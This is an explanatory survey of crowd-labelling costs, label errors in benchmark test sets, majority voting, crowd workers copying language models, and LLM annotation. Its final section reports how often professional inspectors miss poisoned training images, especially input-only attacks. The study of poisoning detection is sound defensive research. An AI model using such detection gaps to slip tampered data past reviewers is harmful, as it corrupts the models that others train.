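| Pay for reading instructions | $6.00 | $14.00 |
| Platform fee | $14.14 | $33.00 |
| Total | $47.14 | $110.00 |

Without the gold questions and instructions, the totals would be $32.14 and $75.00. Tax on the fee may be extra. If a fifth of the workers fail the gold questions and the team replaces them, the full totals rise to about $60 and $138.

The largest uncertainty is the time per label. If each picture takes 20 seconds, as it might when the classes are unfamiliar, the labels for the batch alone cost $143 or $333, including the fee. The team can't avoid this by promising workers that the task is short because, according to Prolific's *Underpaying studies*, the platform calculates the hourly rate from the median time workers actually take.

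Expert time can easily cost more than the crowd. Suppose the reviewer costs $60 an hour and spends 30 seconds on each disputed picture. If workers are right 80% of the time, reviewing 240 pictures adds $120 to the three-label batch, for a total of $167, while reviewing 72 adds $36 to the seven-label batch, for a total of $146. Seven labels are then cheaper and leave fewer errors. If workers are right 95% of the time, three labels produce only about 71 disputed pictures and cost $83 in total, compared with $111 for seven labels. The team can find out which case applies by running a pilot with gold questions before it pays for the whole batch.

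## How many errors remain in crowd-labelled data that is treated as clean?

If three workers are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, a majority vote should leave about 10% of the labels wrong. With seven workers, it should leave about 3% wrong. Researchers have measured actual error rates by auditing the test sets of well-known benchmarks and by asking crowds to relabel pictures whose classes were already known.

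### Errors in benchmark test sets

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that most teams already have trusted examples in the form of a test set. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined how clean such sets are. They audited ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. Checking every example by hand would have cost too much, so they used a method called confident learning to pick out the suspicious ones:

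1. Get a classifier's predictions for examples that it did not see in training.
2. Estimate from these predictions how many examples of each true class carry each label. This gives a matrix much like the one in Gold Loss Correction (GLC), and an estimate of the total number of errors.
3. Score each example by the probability of its given label minus the highest probability of any other label. A picture labelled "husky" that gets 0.1 for "husky" and 0.8 for "wolf" scores −0.7.
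4. Flag the examples with the lowest scores, up to the estimated number of errors.

Five Mechanical Turk workers then reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed a random sample of the flagged examples. The workers could choose the given label, the classifier's preferred label, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted an example as an error unless at least three of the five workers chose the given label. By this rule, about half of the flagged examples were errors, on average across the datasets.

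| Dataset | Content | Labels found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Forum posts | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs of objects | 1.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
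| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | Quick sketches | 10.12% |

The average error rate is 3.3%. The rate for CIFAR-100 also matters for interpreting the GLC experiments, which treated that dataset's original labels as correct. If its training labels are about as accurate as its test labels, a few per cent of the labels in GLC's "clean" trusted set were wrong, and the method still worked well.

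These rates are too low, because the classifier misses some errors. To estimate how many, Northcutt and colleagues asked experts to review 1,934 ImageNet pictures, including one unflagged picture from each class. The experts found a problem with 16% of the unflagged pictures, which suggests that nearly 20% of all the labels have a problem. In more than half of the problem cases in the unflagged group, the given label and another label are both right. Without such pictures, the estimate falls to about 11%.

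Removing the errors hardly changed how 34 ImageNet models ranked. The ranking reversed only on the mislabelled pictures for which workers had agreed on a different label. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on the original labels of these pictures and 29th on the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks learn to reproduce the annotators' habitual mistakes. They calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if mislabelled pictures of this kind made up about 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%.

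The method for finding errors may explain part of this reversal. A ResNet-50 proposed the alternative labels for ImageNet, and a label counted as corrected only if workers accepted the proposal. This favours networks whose predictions resemble ResNet-50's, and ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th to second. The audit also covers only datasets with a fixed list of classes, so its error rates are a poor guide to those in benchmarks where a language model writes free text.

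### What voting removes in practice

Most benchmark labels were checked more thoroughly than a team can check labels it collects itself. CIFAR-10N, which has three crowd labels for each CIFAR-10 training picture, is closer to what an ordinary crowd produces. Workers earned three cents for ten pictures, plus a bonus if they completed more tasks than average. According to *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, the researchers rejected only workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern, and did not use gold questions to approve or refuse work.

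About 17.7% of the individual labels were wrong, and a majority vote reduced this to 9.03%. That is higher than expected from three independent workers with the same individual error rate. Their majority vote would leave about 6% of the labels wrong if mistakes were spread evenly over the other nine classes, or about 8% if every mistake on a class went to the same wrong label.

The errors also cluster on particular pictures. All three workers were right on 59.8% of the pictures, compared with the 56% expected if they made mistakes independently. All three gave the same wrong label on about 240 pictures (0.48%), whereas independent mistakes spread evenly over the classes would have produced about three such pictures. CIFAR-10's reference label may itself be wrong for some of the 240, since Northcutt and colleagues found a similar rate of errors in the dataset's test set.

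Of the pictures on which all three workers agree, 0.8% have the wrong label, so a trusted set of 500 drawn only from them would contain about four errors instead of 45. But this restriction would discard 40% of the pictures, most of them presumably difficult.

Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025), in *crowd-hpo*, give the same two error rates for five other collections. The table puts them beside CIFAR-10N.

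| Dataset | Task | Labels per example | Wrong single labels | Wrong after majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N | Small photographs, 10 classes | 3.0 | 17.7% | 9.0% |
| Sentence polarity | Positive or negative film-review sentences | 5.5 | 20.9% | 11.0% |
| dopanim | Lookalike animals, 15 classes | 5.0 | 32.7% | 19.3% |
| LabelMe | Photographs of scenes, 8 classes | 2.5 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
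| Music genres | Song clips, 10 classes | 4.2 | 44.0% | 30.3% |
| Reuters | News articles, 8 classes | 3.0 | 40.4% | 35.5% |

Voting never removes much more than half of the errors in these datasets, and on LabelMe and Reuters it removes about a tenth. The film-review sentences are the fairest test of the voting formula because they have only two classes. Five or six independent workers with an error rate of 20.9% would leave about 6.5% of the labels wrong, but the vote left 11%.

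Two labels per example are no better than one if the team settles ties at random, because the vote then picks one worker's label at random when the two disagree and changes nothing when they agree. Herde and colleagues also made versions of each dataset with at most two randomly chosen labels per example. Voting changed the error rate by less than two percentage points in all five. The second label is still useful for finding disputed examples to review.

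### How human errors differ from random flips

Most experiments on label noise, including the main tests of GLC, change labels at random according to a fixed matrix. The labels in CIFAR-10N and its companion set, CIFAR-100N, differ from these randomly changed labels in several ways.

Crowd workers favour some labels over others. In CIFAR-10N, they chose "automobile" more readily than "truck" and "horse" more readily than "deer". CIFAR-100N has one worker's label for each of 50,000 pictures in 100 classes, and 40.2% of these labels are wrong. Each class has 500 pictures, but workers used the label "man" at least 750 times and "streetcar" only about 200 times. Their mistakes also fall mostly on a few similar classes. For example, about 20% of snake and worm pictures carry each other's label.

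The errors also depend on the individual picture, which a class matrix cannot represent. To test this, the researchers sorted the pictures in each CIFAR-10 class into five groups by similarity of features and counted how often each wrong label occurred in each group. The pattern of errors was nearly the same across the five groups with random flips, but differed clearly with the human labels. The reported p-value, about 10⁻³⁶, overstates the certainty because its ten repetitions reused the same labels, but the result fits the clustering of errors on particular pictures.

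Human errors do more damage to training than random ones. The researchers generated artificial labels with the same class-by-class error rates as the human ones and trained networks on both. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training was 4.4 to 9.0 percentage points less accurate with the human labels than with the artificial ones, depending on the version of the human labels. The same change lowered the accuracy of Forward, an earlier matrix-based correction that GLC competed with, by 4.3 to 7.1 points. With a single human label per image, Forward improved on ordinary training by only about one point, from 85.5% to 86.7%. The researchers think people mislabel pictures that really are misleading, which makes the errors easier for a network to memorise.

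On CIFAR-100, human and artificial label noise led to accuracies only about one point apart with ordinary training, and almost equal with the Forward method. Divide-Mix, which discards suspicious labels but keeps the pictures as unlabelled data, reached about 95.2% accuracy with CIFAR-10N's single labels, nearly the same as with clean labels. It uses no trusted set, so a team whose only problem is ordinary crowd errors on simple pictures may not need one.

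### Which errors extra votes cure

Collecting more votes per example corrects careless mistakes. It helps with missing expertise only while enough workers know the answer, and it does not resolve ambiguous examples or correct errors caused by faulty instructions.

Careless workers make mistakes mostly independently of one another, so their errors tend to cancel out in a vote. Workers who paste the question into the same language model may repeat one another's mistakes, which weakens this effect. Screening workers can be cheaper than voting. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment on Mechanical Turk by Peer, Vosgerau and Acquisti, in which admitting only workers with a good record reduced the share who were not paying attention from 33% to under 1%.

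The number of labels each worker supplies also matters. *Adversarial Learning from Crowds* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 44 people who labelled the music genres were 73% accurate on average. Yet only 56% of their labels were correct, so the busiest workers must have been less accurate than the rest. The accuracy of a vote depends on this lower figure. A team can limit the problem by capping the number of examples per worker.

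When workers lack knowledge, extra votes correct errors only if enough of the workers know the right answer. With the lookalike animals, most people could name the right species more often than not, and five votes reduced the error rate from 32.7% to 19.3%. For shrews, pine trees and streetcars in CIFAR-100N, however, a wrong class was the most common answer, so more votes would only confirm it. Ignorance may not always have been the cause. Workers had to choose one of 20 broad groups before they saw the finer classes, so some who recognised a streetcar may have looked for it in the wrong group.

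Some pictures have no single right label. CIFAR-100 contains pictures of a man holding a flatfish, which the dataset labels "flatfish" and workers tended to label "man". If 60% of people would say "man", a vote among a thousand workers will almost certainly choose "man", but this does not make "flatfish" wrong. Even expert reviewers of ImageNet, who spent 67 seconds on each label and looked up unfamiliar classes, disagreed on 23% of the pictures until they discussed them. The remedy is to accept several labels, record the share of votes each label received, or leave such pictures out.

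Faulty instructions can mislead every worker who follows them. ImageNet has two classes named "crane" and two named "maillot", so a worker who sees only the name cannot tell which class is meant. The form that Northcutt and colleagues used may have caused a subtler problem. Workers spent five seconds on each picture and could choose the given label, the software's alternative, "both" or "neither". On the flagged pictures that both workers and experts reviewed, workers rejected the given label 42% of the time and experts 41%. But workers chose the software's alternative for 24.7% of the pictures, while experts chose it for 17.7% and answered "neither" more often. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that the experts knew of a better label than the two on offer. Five more workers using the same form would probably have repeated the error, but letting workers type another label might have exposed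 it.

### When agreement decides what enters the set

A team that keeps only examples with high agreement among workers can overestimate how clean they are. The best-documented case is a dispute about ImageNet. Its creators collected candidate pictures with search engines and showed each one to several workers with a class name. They kept the pictures that a convincing majority selected as showing that class. The share of workers who select a picture is its selection frequency.

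In 2019, Recht and colleagues repeated this process to build a new test set, ImageNet-v2. They gathered candidates from the photo site Flickr and had about ten workers judge each picture to measure its selection frequency, as they also did for part of the original test set. They then chose new pictures so that the measured frequencies in each class matched. The two sets should have been equally difficult, but models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new one. Recht and colleagues found little evidence that years of research had overfitted models to the old test set, so most of the drop remained unexplained.

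Engstrom and colleagues traced most of it to noise in the selection frequencies. They compare the problem to flipping many fair coins ten times each. A few will land heads every time and look like two-headed coins, and only new flips can show the difference.

For example, suppose that 90% of workers would select a clear picture and 70% would select a doubtful one. Clear pictures make up 80% of the original set but only 20% of the new, unfiltered pool of candidates. The chance that exactly nine of ten workers select a picture is 39% if it is clear and 12% if it is doubtful.

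- In the original set, 0.8 × 0.39 = 0.31 are clear and 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.024 are doubtful, so 7% of the pictures with nine votes are doubtful.
- In the new pool, 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.078 are clear and 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.096 are doubtful, so 55% of them are doubtful.

Both groups have a measured frequency of 90%, but the average true frequency is 89% in the original set and 79% in the new pool. Matching the groups by measured frequency therefore makes the new set harder.

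More workers per picture reduce the bias but don't remove it. Engstrom and colleagues derive this from a simplified model in which the true frequencies follow beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If the new pool has the distribution Beta(α, β), the original set has Beta(α + 1, β), and n workers judge each picture, the new test set is a mixture:

n/(n + α + β) × (original distribution) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × (unfiltered pool).

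With α = β = 2, using ten workers produces a set that is 71% like the original and 29% like the unfiltered pool. With 40 workers, the resemblance to the unfiltered pool falls to 9%.

Engstrom and colleagues then showed both sets to new workers, 40 per picture. Recht and colleagues had found a slightly higher average selection frequency for the new set (73%) than for the original (71%), but in the new measurements the new set's average was lower, at 80.7% compared with 85.2%.

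The second crowd had better pay and stricter screening, which probably explains why both figures rose. To check that the bias did not come from these changes, Engstrom and colleagues reanalysed the first crowd's votes. When they matched pictures using five workers instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points. When they chose pictures using one group of votes and measured them using another, the first group overstated the true frequency by two to three points.

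Before correction, models lost 11.7 ± 1.0 points of accuracy on ImageNet-v2. Reweighting its pictures to match the original set's selection frequencies, as measured by the 40 new workers, reduced the loss to 5.7 points. Even 40 votes contain some noise, and modelling that noise statistically lowered the estimate to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. The noise therefore accounts for about 8 of the 11.7 points. The exact share depends on the statistical model, and a standard correction with different assumptions left a loss of 4.6 points. The rest may come from real differences between the pictures or from sources of bias that the statistical model leaves out, such as some workers selecting more pictures than others regardless of what the pictures show.

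A team building a trusted set should use separate votes to choose examples and to check their labels. If the team keeps pictures because three workers agreed on them, that agreement overstates how often new workers would agree. A fourth worker's answers on the chosen pictures would give a fairer estimate, but would not reveal mistakes that nearly everyone makes.

### Choosing a method's settings with crowd labels

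Besides training and repairing models, teams use held-out examples to choose a method's settings, such as how fast the network learns and for how long. Researchers often assume that these examples have correct labels. Crowd labels can do the job if the errors are unrelated to the models' own mistakes. Suppose a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, spread evenly over the other classes. With K classes, a model whose true accuracy is A will score

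(1 − ε)A + ε(1 − A)/(K − 1).

With ten classes and 20% of the labels wrong, a model with 90% accuracy scores 72.2% and one with 85% accuracy scores 68.3%. Both scores are below the true accuracy, but the better model still scores higher. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.9, so the team needs somewhat more examples to be sure of it.

A model that shares the crowd's mistakes can rank above a more accurate one. Suppose 10% of the held-out pictures are huskies in snow that the crowd labelled "wolf", and all other labels are right. A perfect model scores 90%, while a model that makes only the crowd's mistake scores 100%. Northcutt and colleagues warn that researchers may have selected large networks in this way over the years.

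Herde and colleagues tested how well crowd labels work for this purpose on real data. They used 13 methods for training on crowd labels and 35 datasets, made up of seven versions of each of the five collections in the table above. Some versions keep only the worst labels, so the share of wrong labels after voting ranges from 11% to 87%. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 combinations of settings and compared several rules for choosing among them. One rule measures accuracy against the majority vote. Others give more weight to workers whom the method estimates to be accurate, or measure how well the model predicts each worker's answers. An "ensemble" rule ranks the combinations by each of these measures and picks the one with the best average rank.

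Choosing settings with the true labels worked best overall, but the ensemble rule came fairly close. The majority-vote rule did worse than the ensemble but still clearly beat the default settings. So a team that only wants to tune a method can probably do without a carefully reviewed set.

The comparison averages ranks over all 35 datasets, so it doesn't show how the answer changes with the share of wrong labels, a limitation that Herde and colleagues acknowledge. One extreme case suggests that this share matters. In the version of the music dataset with 87% of labels wrong, a method called CrowdLayer had a test error of 79.7% with its default settings and 80.5% with settings chosen by majority vote. The ensemble rule reduced the error to 74.3%, the same as choosing settings with the true labels. A network trained on correct labels had an error of 20.3%, so choosing better settings did not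 make up for the wrong labels.

The choice of settings also affects which method looks best. On the Reuters articles, CrowdLayer ranked first with default settings. After the researchers tuned every method on clean labels, it fell to fifth, and the method that had ranked ninth moved to first. Published comparisons at default settings are therefore weak evidence about which method a team should use.

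### Adversarial training on crowd labels

Wrong labels may do more harm when a defence trains on deliberately altered inputs. Adversarial training is much like the backdoor repair method I-BAU, but it searches for the most damaging small change to each input separately. If a husky in the training data is labelled "wolf", the model also learns to label altered versions of the picture "wolf".

Chen and colleagues studied a related problem, in which an attacker alters inputs after training and the only training labels come from a crowd. They found that models trained on crowd labels were usually much easier to fool than models trained on the true labels. Their method, A-LFC, treats the true labels as unknown and repeats these steps:

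1. Train the classifier on the original and the altered inputs, using the current probabilities for each true label.
2. Re-estimate each worker's confusion matrix, as in the Dawid–Skene model.
3. Update the label probabilities by combining the workers' answers with the classifier's predictions on both versions of the input.
4. Search for new alterations that do the most damage to the updated classifier.

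The update in step 3 is

q_i(k) ∝ [Π θ⁽ʲ⁾_{k, y_ij}] × [α p(k | x_i) + (1 − α) p(k | x′_i)].

The product comes from the Dawid–Skene model. The altered input is x′_i, and α, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.5, balances the two predictions. The classifier therefore helps correct the workers, which the Dawid–Skene model alone can't do.

Chen and colleagues tested A-LFC on LabelMe, the music genres and the film-review sentences. Averaged over the three datasets and four kinds of attack, its accuracy on altered inputs was 10.05% higher than CrowdLayer's when the attacker knew the model's parameters, and 11.34% higher when the attacker had to design the alterations on a substitute model. CrowdLayer did slightly better in some of the substitute-model tests with small alterations.

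It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the way A-LFC handles crowd labels. None of the four methods in the comparison was designed to resist altered inputs, and Chen and colleagues did not test the obvious alternative, ordinary adversarial training on majority-vote labels. They also left data poisoning to future work, so their results don't show whether A-LFC would protect a model if an attacker altered its training pictures before the crowd labelled them.

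## Do language models spoil crowd labels, or can they replace them?

Workers who ask the same language model give the same wrong answers, and their agreement makes those answers look correct. The harm to a trusted set depends on how many workers do this and how accurate the model is. If the model is accurate enough, the team could use it to label the data and pay people only to check the labels.

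### How often workers consult a model

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early estimate of how often crowd workers use language models. They paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. To detect model use, they trained a classifier on summaries that people had written before ChatGPT existed and on summaries that ChatGPT produced. Of the 46 new summaries, the classifier gave 21 (46%) a probability above 50% of coming from a model, and 15 (33%) a probability above 98%. Keystroke records offered some support for the classifier, which at the stricter cut-off labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. With so few summaries, though, the 95% intervals for the two estimates together span 20% to 61%.

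*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up on Prolific, tested ways to prevent this by giving 720 workers nine versions of the same task. Estimated use fell from 27.6% with no restrictions to 15.9% when the instructions directly asked workers not to use a model and the abstract was shown as an image, so that they could not copy its text. Asking workers afterwards was unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 caught by the strictest tests admitted using a model. The summaries that the classifier attributed to models kept more of the abstract's essential terms than the others did, but were also more alike.

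Both studies used a task that is tedious for people and easy for ChatGPT, so their figures probably overstate how often workers get help with simple labels. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of work. It matches the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all weekly ChatGPT users, with records of 712,930 submissions. Although 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and that share did not detectably rise over more than three years. The 5% of workers who used it most made 64% of the assisted submissions.

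About half of the assisted submissions included choices, ratings or exact answers, so workers use AI on labelling tasks too. They also risked little by doing so, since researchers paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came with instructions clearly prohibiting AI. The 1% figure could be too low, because most of these workers also used other AI services that the study did not observe. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly.

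The platform makes a large difference to how many workers use language models. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same survey about drones on two platforms in 2025. They suspected that 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk used a model. They had no independent record of who did, and relied on signs of copying and pasting and on participants' own reports. Mechanical Turk has since closed, but some of its workers may have moved elsewhere.

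### Automated respondents and the checks against them

A program can also complete a task with no person involved. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), by Gordon and colleagues, covers 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. The researchers flagged 11–16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk as automated, and at most 1% elsewhere. These respondents' answers looked more like those of old-fashioned scripts than of language models.

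*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) reports more worrying results. Between 6% and 41% of participants, depending on the platform, failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The two studies used different tests, which may explain much of the gap between their results. Carelessness may also make people fail more often at home than in front of a researcher.

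Prolific funded the first study and supplied its detector. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector was tested in a trial and correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that AI can infiltrate surveys, objects that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the tool. Even if the results are accurate, a detector that misses about 2% of AI respondents could still catch all 125.

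Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?* describes two kinds of check. One looks for signs such as pasting and switching tabs, but only on free-text questions. The other looks for automated behaviour on every type of question. Neither is designed to catch a person who asks a chatbot about a picture and then clicks on a label. Prolific also asks workers for new video selfies at unannounced times, which helps confirm who holds the account but not how that person chooses answers.

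Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, ran nine automated set-ups through a survey 40 times each. No single check reliably caught all of them. Free-text answers best distinguished them from people, but a pure labelling task collects none. A team could add a short question asking the worker to explain one choice.

Because a few workers account for most of the assisted submissions, selecting workers may help more than inspecting individual answers. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) recommends recruiting broadly for a first study, then inviting only those who do good work to the main one.

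### When three of five workers copy one model

Suppose five workers label each picture "husky" or "wolf", and each is right 80% of the time. If they work independently, the majority is right on 94.2% of the pictures. Now suppose three of them copy a model that is right 90% of the time. Those three always form a majority, so the labels are as accurate as the model. Out of 500 labels, 50 are wrong instead of 29, even though the model is more accurate than any worker.

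The table shows how the meaning of agreement changes, if the two honest workers' mistakes are unrelated to the model's.

| Vote | Five independent workers: share of pictures | Majority is wrong | Three copy the model: share of pictures | Majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 33% | 0.1% | 58% | 0.7% |
| 4–1 | 42% | 1.5% | 32% | 10% |
| 3–2 | 26% | 20% | 10% | 64% |

Unanimous votes become much more common, which a team would normally take as a sign of better labels. A 3–2 vote now occurs only when both honest workers contradict the model, and they are usually right when they do. Copying would improve the labels if the model were right more than 94.2% of the time. Even then, the remaining errors would be in the kinds of picture the model tends to get wrong.

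This situation should be very rare at the rate Sehgal and colleagues observed. If 1% of workers copy the same model and the team assigns workers at random, at least three of five will be copiers on about one picture in 100,000. This rises to one in 220 if 8% copy, and to one in six if 30% copy, as in the early summarisation studies.

Dawid and Skene's method does not solve the problem, because it infers workers' accuracy from their agreement with one another. Three workers who copy the same answers agree on every picture, so the method rates them as perfect. The honest workers agree with the copied answers on 74% of the pictures (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), so the method underrates their accuracy. Separate queries to one model can give slightly different answers, which weakens this effect but does not remove it.

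Gold questions can fail too, because a copier scores about 90% on typical gold pictures and an honest worker about 80%. A pass mark of 85% would tend to keep the copiers and reject the honest workers. In practice, many people who use models seem to copy less thoroughly. Xu and Malkin included a multiple-choice comprehension question that three leading chatbots answered correctly. Only 67.4% of the suspected model users got it right, compared with 90.9% of the other participants. Xu and Malkin think some people use a model for written answers and click carelessly through the rest. Ordinary gold questions would still catch these workers. To catch careful copiers, the team could add gold pictures that common models get wrong but people usually get right.

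### Testing whether workers add anything to the model

The team can also look for copying by labelling the pictures with a model itself. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, score each worker on information that the model's labels do not already contain:

1. Label the pictures with a model and group them by its answers.
2. Within each group, measure how often the worker and another worker give the same label to the same picture.
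3. Subtract how often their labels match when the two workers are looking at different pictures from that group.

Suppose the model labels 100 pictures "wolf", but only 80 show wolves and the other 20 show huskies. Two honest workers who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of these pictures. Each answers "wolf" 68% of the time, so their labels for different pictures match 0.68² + 0.32² = 56% of the time. Their score is the difference, 0.12. A copier always answers "wolf", so it matches an honest worker's label 68% of the time whether the pictures are the same or different, and its score is 0.

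Zhang and colleagues tested the method on real crowd labels after replacing some workers with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and the rest nearly always gave the most common label. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen original worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheat, so 0.5 means the method does no better than chance.

| Data | Simple agreement | Dawid–Skene | Comparison with a model's labels |
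|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, five labels each | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Preferences between two chatbot answers | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The method often works when the team has model labels for only half of the examples. It is most reliable when the team uses the same model as the copiers, but the team may have to guess which model that is. The tests used older models and tasks in which opinions differ. Workers who blend their own opinion with the model's answer are also harder to identify than those who only copy it.

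### Labelling with models directly

If the copied answers are good, the team could query the model directly instead of paying workers. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) cites an early result by Gilardi and colleagues, in which ChatGPT outperformed crowd workers at labelling text by about 25 percentage points, at a thirtieth of the cost.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, made a broader comparison using yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science papers, such as whether a text is about fiscal policy. They drew 100 texts for each. The three researchers, all PhD students, and 13 language models labelled the texts separately, with the same instructions. They also had 165 crowd workers label 20 texts from each task.

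The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. On the seven tasks where they agreed with one another most, their average agreement was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an agreement with them of 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the researchers' agreement with one another was only 0.28, and the same models' agreement with them was 0.29 to 0.44. In both groups of tasks, crowd workers agreed with the researchers less than the models did.

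This is good evidence that recent models can replace ordinary crowd workers on such texts. It is weaker evidence that they match experts, because the researchers had no training or practice on these tasks and would probably have agreed more if they had. GPT-5.5 also helped draft the instructions, which may have made them easier for models to follow. Agreement with people also does not guarantee accuracy, especially when the people disagree among themselves.

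These results cover only text, so a team labelling images would need to run its own pilot. General image models can fail badly on particular kinds of images, as CLIP did on house numbers.

### When a model disagrees with a human label

A language model can also help to find errors in existing human labels, as ordinary classifiers did in the audit by Northcutt and colleagues. Results from Nakamura and colleagues help to explain why a label flagged by a model is not necessarily wrong. They compared each model with one researcher at a time. In the tasks with higher agreement, the models differed from that researcher on about 11% of texts where the other two researchers agreed, and on 34% where those two disagreed. The models also disagreed more with one another on texts that people disagreed on. Disagreement is therefore often a sign of a hard text or unclear instructions, and not necessarily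 of careless labelling.

Better instructions can resolve many of these cases. When the researchers added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases to one task, agreement among the three researchers rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64, but two of the smaller models did worse with the longer instructions.

### Mistakes that models share

Models are cheap, and a team can relabel everything overnight if it changes a definition. However, models have learned from much of the same text and images, so their votes are not independent. *IFRS Compliance Verification* cites a finding by Balasubramanian and colleagues that such correlations can change which label is most likely to be right. Choosing models from different developers may help. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful election-related posts, reports that voting among models generally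 brought their labels closer to the crowd's majority labels, particularly when the models came from different families.

That comparison treats the crowd's labels as the standard, which becomes less informative if the workers consulted models themselves.

The problem is more serious when the labelling model makes the same mistakes as the data it is meant to check. Suppose the web scrape labels every husky in snow "wolf", and the model has learned the same association from similar web pages. The trusted set will then also label those pictures "wolf". Because the two sources agree, Gold Loss Correction will estimate that the scrape contains no such errors. The mistake will remain however many pictures the model labels, so a few hundred labels from people who can tell a husky from a wolf would be more useful.

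### Combining models and people

Nakamura and colleagues propose dividing the work between people and models. People first label a small random sample and fix the instructions. Several models then label further samples, and people review the texts on which the models disagree. The team drops any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with one another. As with human votes, people also need to check a random sample that includes texts on which all the models agree.

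The random sample can also correct an estimate based on the models' labels. Nakamura and colleagues use this correction to estimate how many texts are ambiguous, but it works for any yes-or-no property. For each item i, it replaces the models' answer Â_i with

Ã_i = Â_i + (S_i/π)(A_i − Â_i),

where A_i is the human answer, S_i is 1 if a person checked the item and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the team chose it for checking.

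Suppose the team has 10,000 pictures labelled "husky" and wants to know how many show wolves. The models label 1,000 of them as wolves. People check 500 pictures at random, so π is 0.05, and find 20 wolves that the models missed and ten huskies that the models called wolves. The models therefore undercounted wolves by ten in the sample, which scales to 10/0.05 = 200 in the whole collection, so the corrected estimate is 1,200, or 12%. Its standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for an estimate from the 500 human labels alone. To get the same precision without the models, people would have to check nearly 900 pictures. Less accurate models would save less work, and very poor ones could make the estimate worse than one from the human labels alone.

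The correction improves the estimated total but does not identify which of the 9,500 unchecked pictures have wrong labels. The improved total may be enough to estimate the error rates used in Gold Loss Correction. A defence that trains directly on the trusted examples needs the individual labels to be right, so the unchecked pictures would still count as untrusted data.

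## Can people or software find tampered examples, and what does a missed one cost?

A trusted set can have perfect labels and still contain pictures that an attacker has altered. The professional inspectors in the study by Zeng and colleagues missed most such pictures. Some defences fail when their trusted set contains a few poisoned examples, or even one. Software that picks out clean examples has done better than people in its developers' tests, provided that most of the data are clean.

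### What professional inspectors caught

Zeng and colleagues made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, one for each of 16 attacks. Every set had 100 poisoned pictures, in the same positions. The researchers recruited 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies and assigned three to each set. Each inspector saw only one set, so they couldn't learn from one attack how to spot another. The inspectors saw each picture beside its label and decided whether it was clean and matched the label.

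| What the attacker changed | Attacks | Inspectors | Poisons missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 3 | 8.3% |
| Label and input | 10 | 30 | 10.8% |
| Input only | 5 | 15 | over 86% |

The inspectors also rejected 9.13% of the clean pictures. Rejecting pictures at random at that rate would miss about 91% of the poisoned ones, so the inspectors did only slightly better than guessing on input-only attacks.

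Visible triggers seem to have helped inspectors very little. The ten attacks that changed both label and input included patches, watermarks and reflections, but inspectors missed at least as many of these poisoned examples as they did when only the label was wrong. Inspectors probably relied mostly on the wrong label to spot poisoned examples.

If the team's trusted set consisted of the pictures that one inspector accepted, about 1.3% of them would be poisoned after a typical attack on both label and input. After an input-only attack, 9.5% would be poisoned, barely less than the initial 10%.

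These rates are rough. The figure for label-only attacks comes from three people who made 300 judgements about the same 100 poisoned images and missed 25 times. Three of the five input-only attacks are versions of Narcissus, so the 86% depends heavily on one design, which Zeng and several of the same colleagues created. The study used only one dataset, of images 32 pixels wide, and Zeng and colleagues leave the effects of resolution and subject matter to future work.

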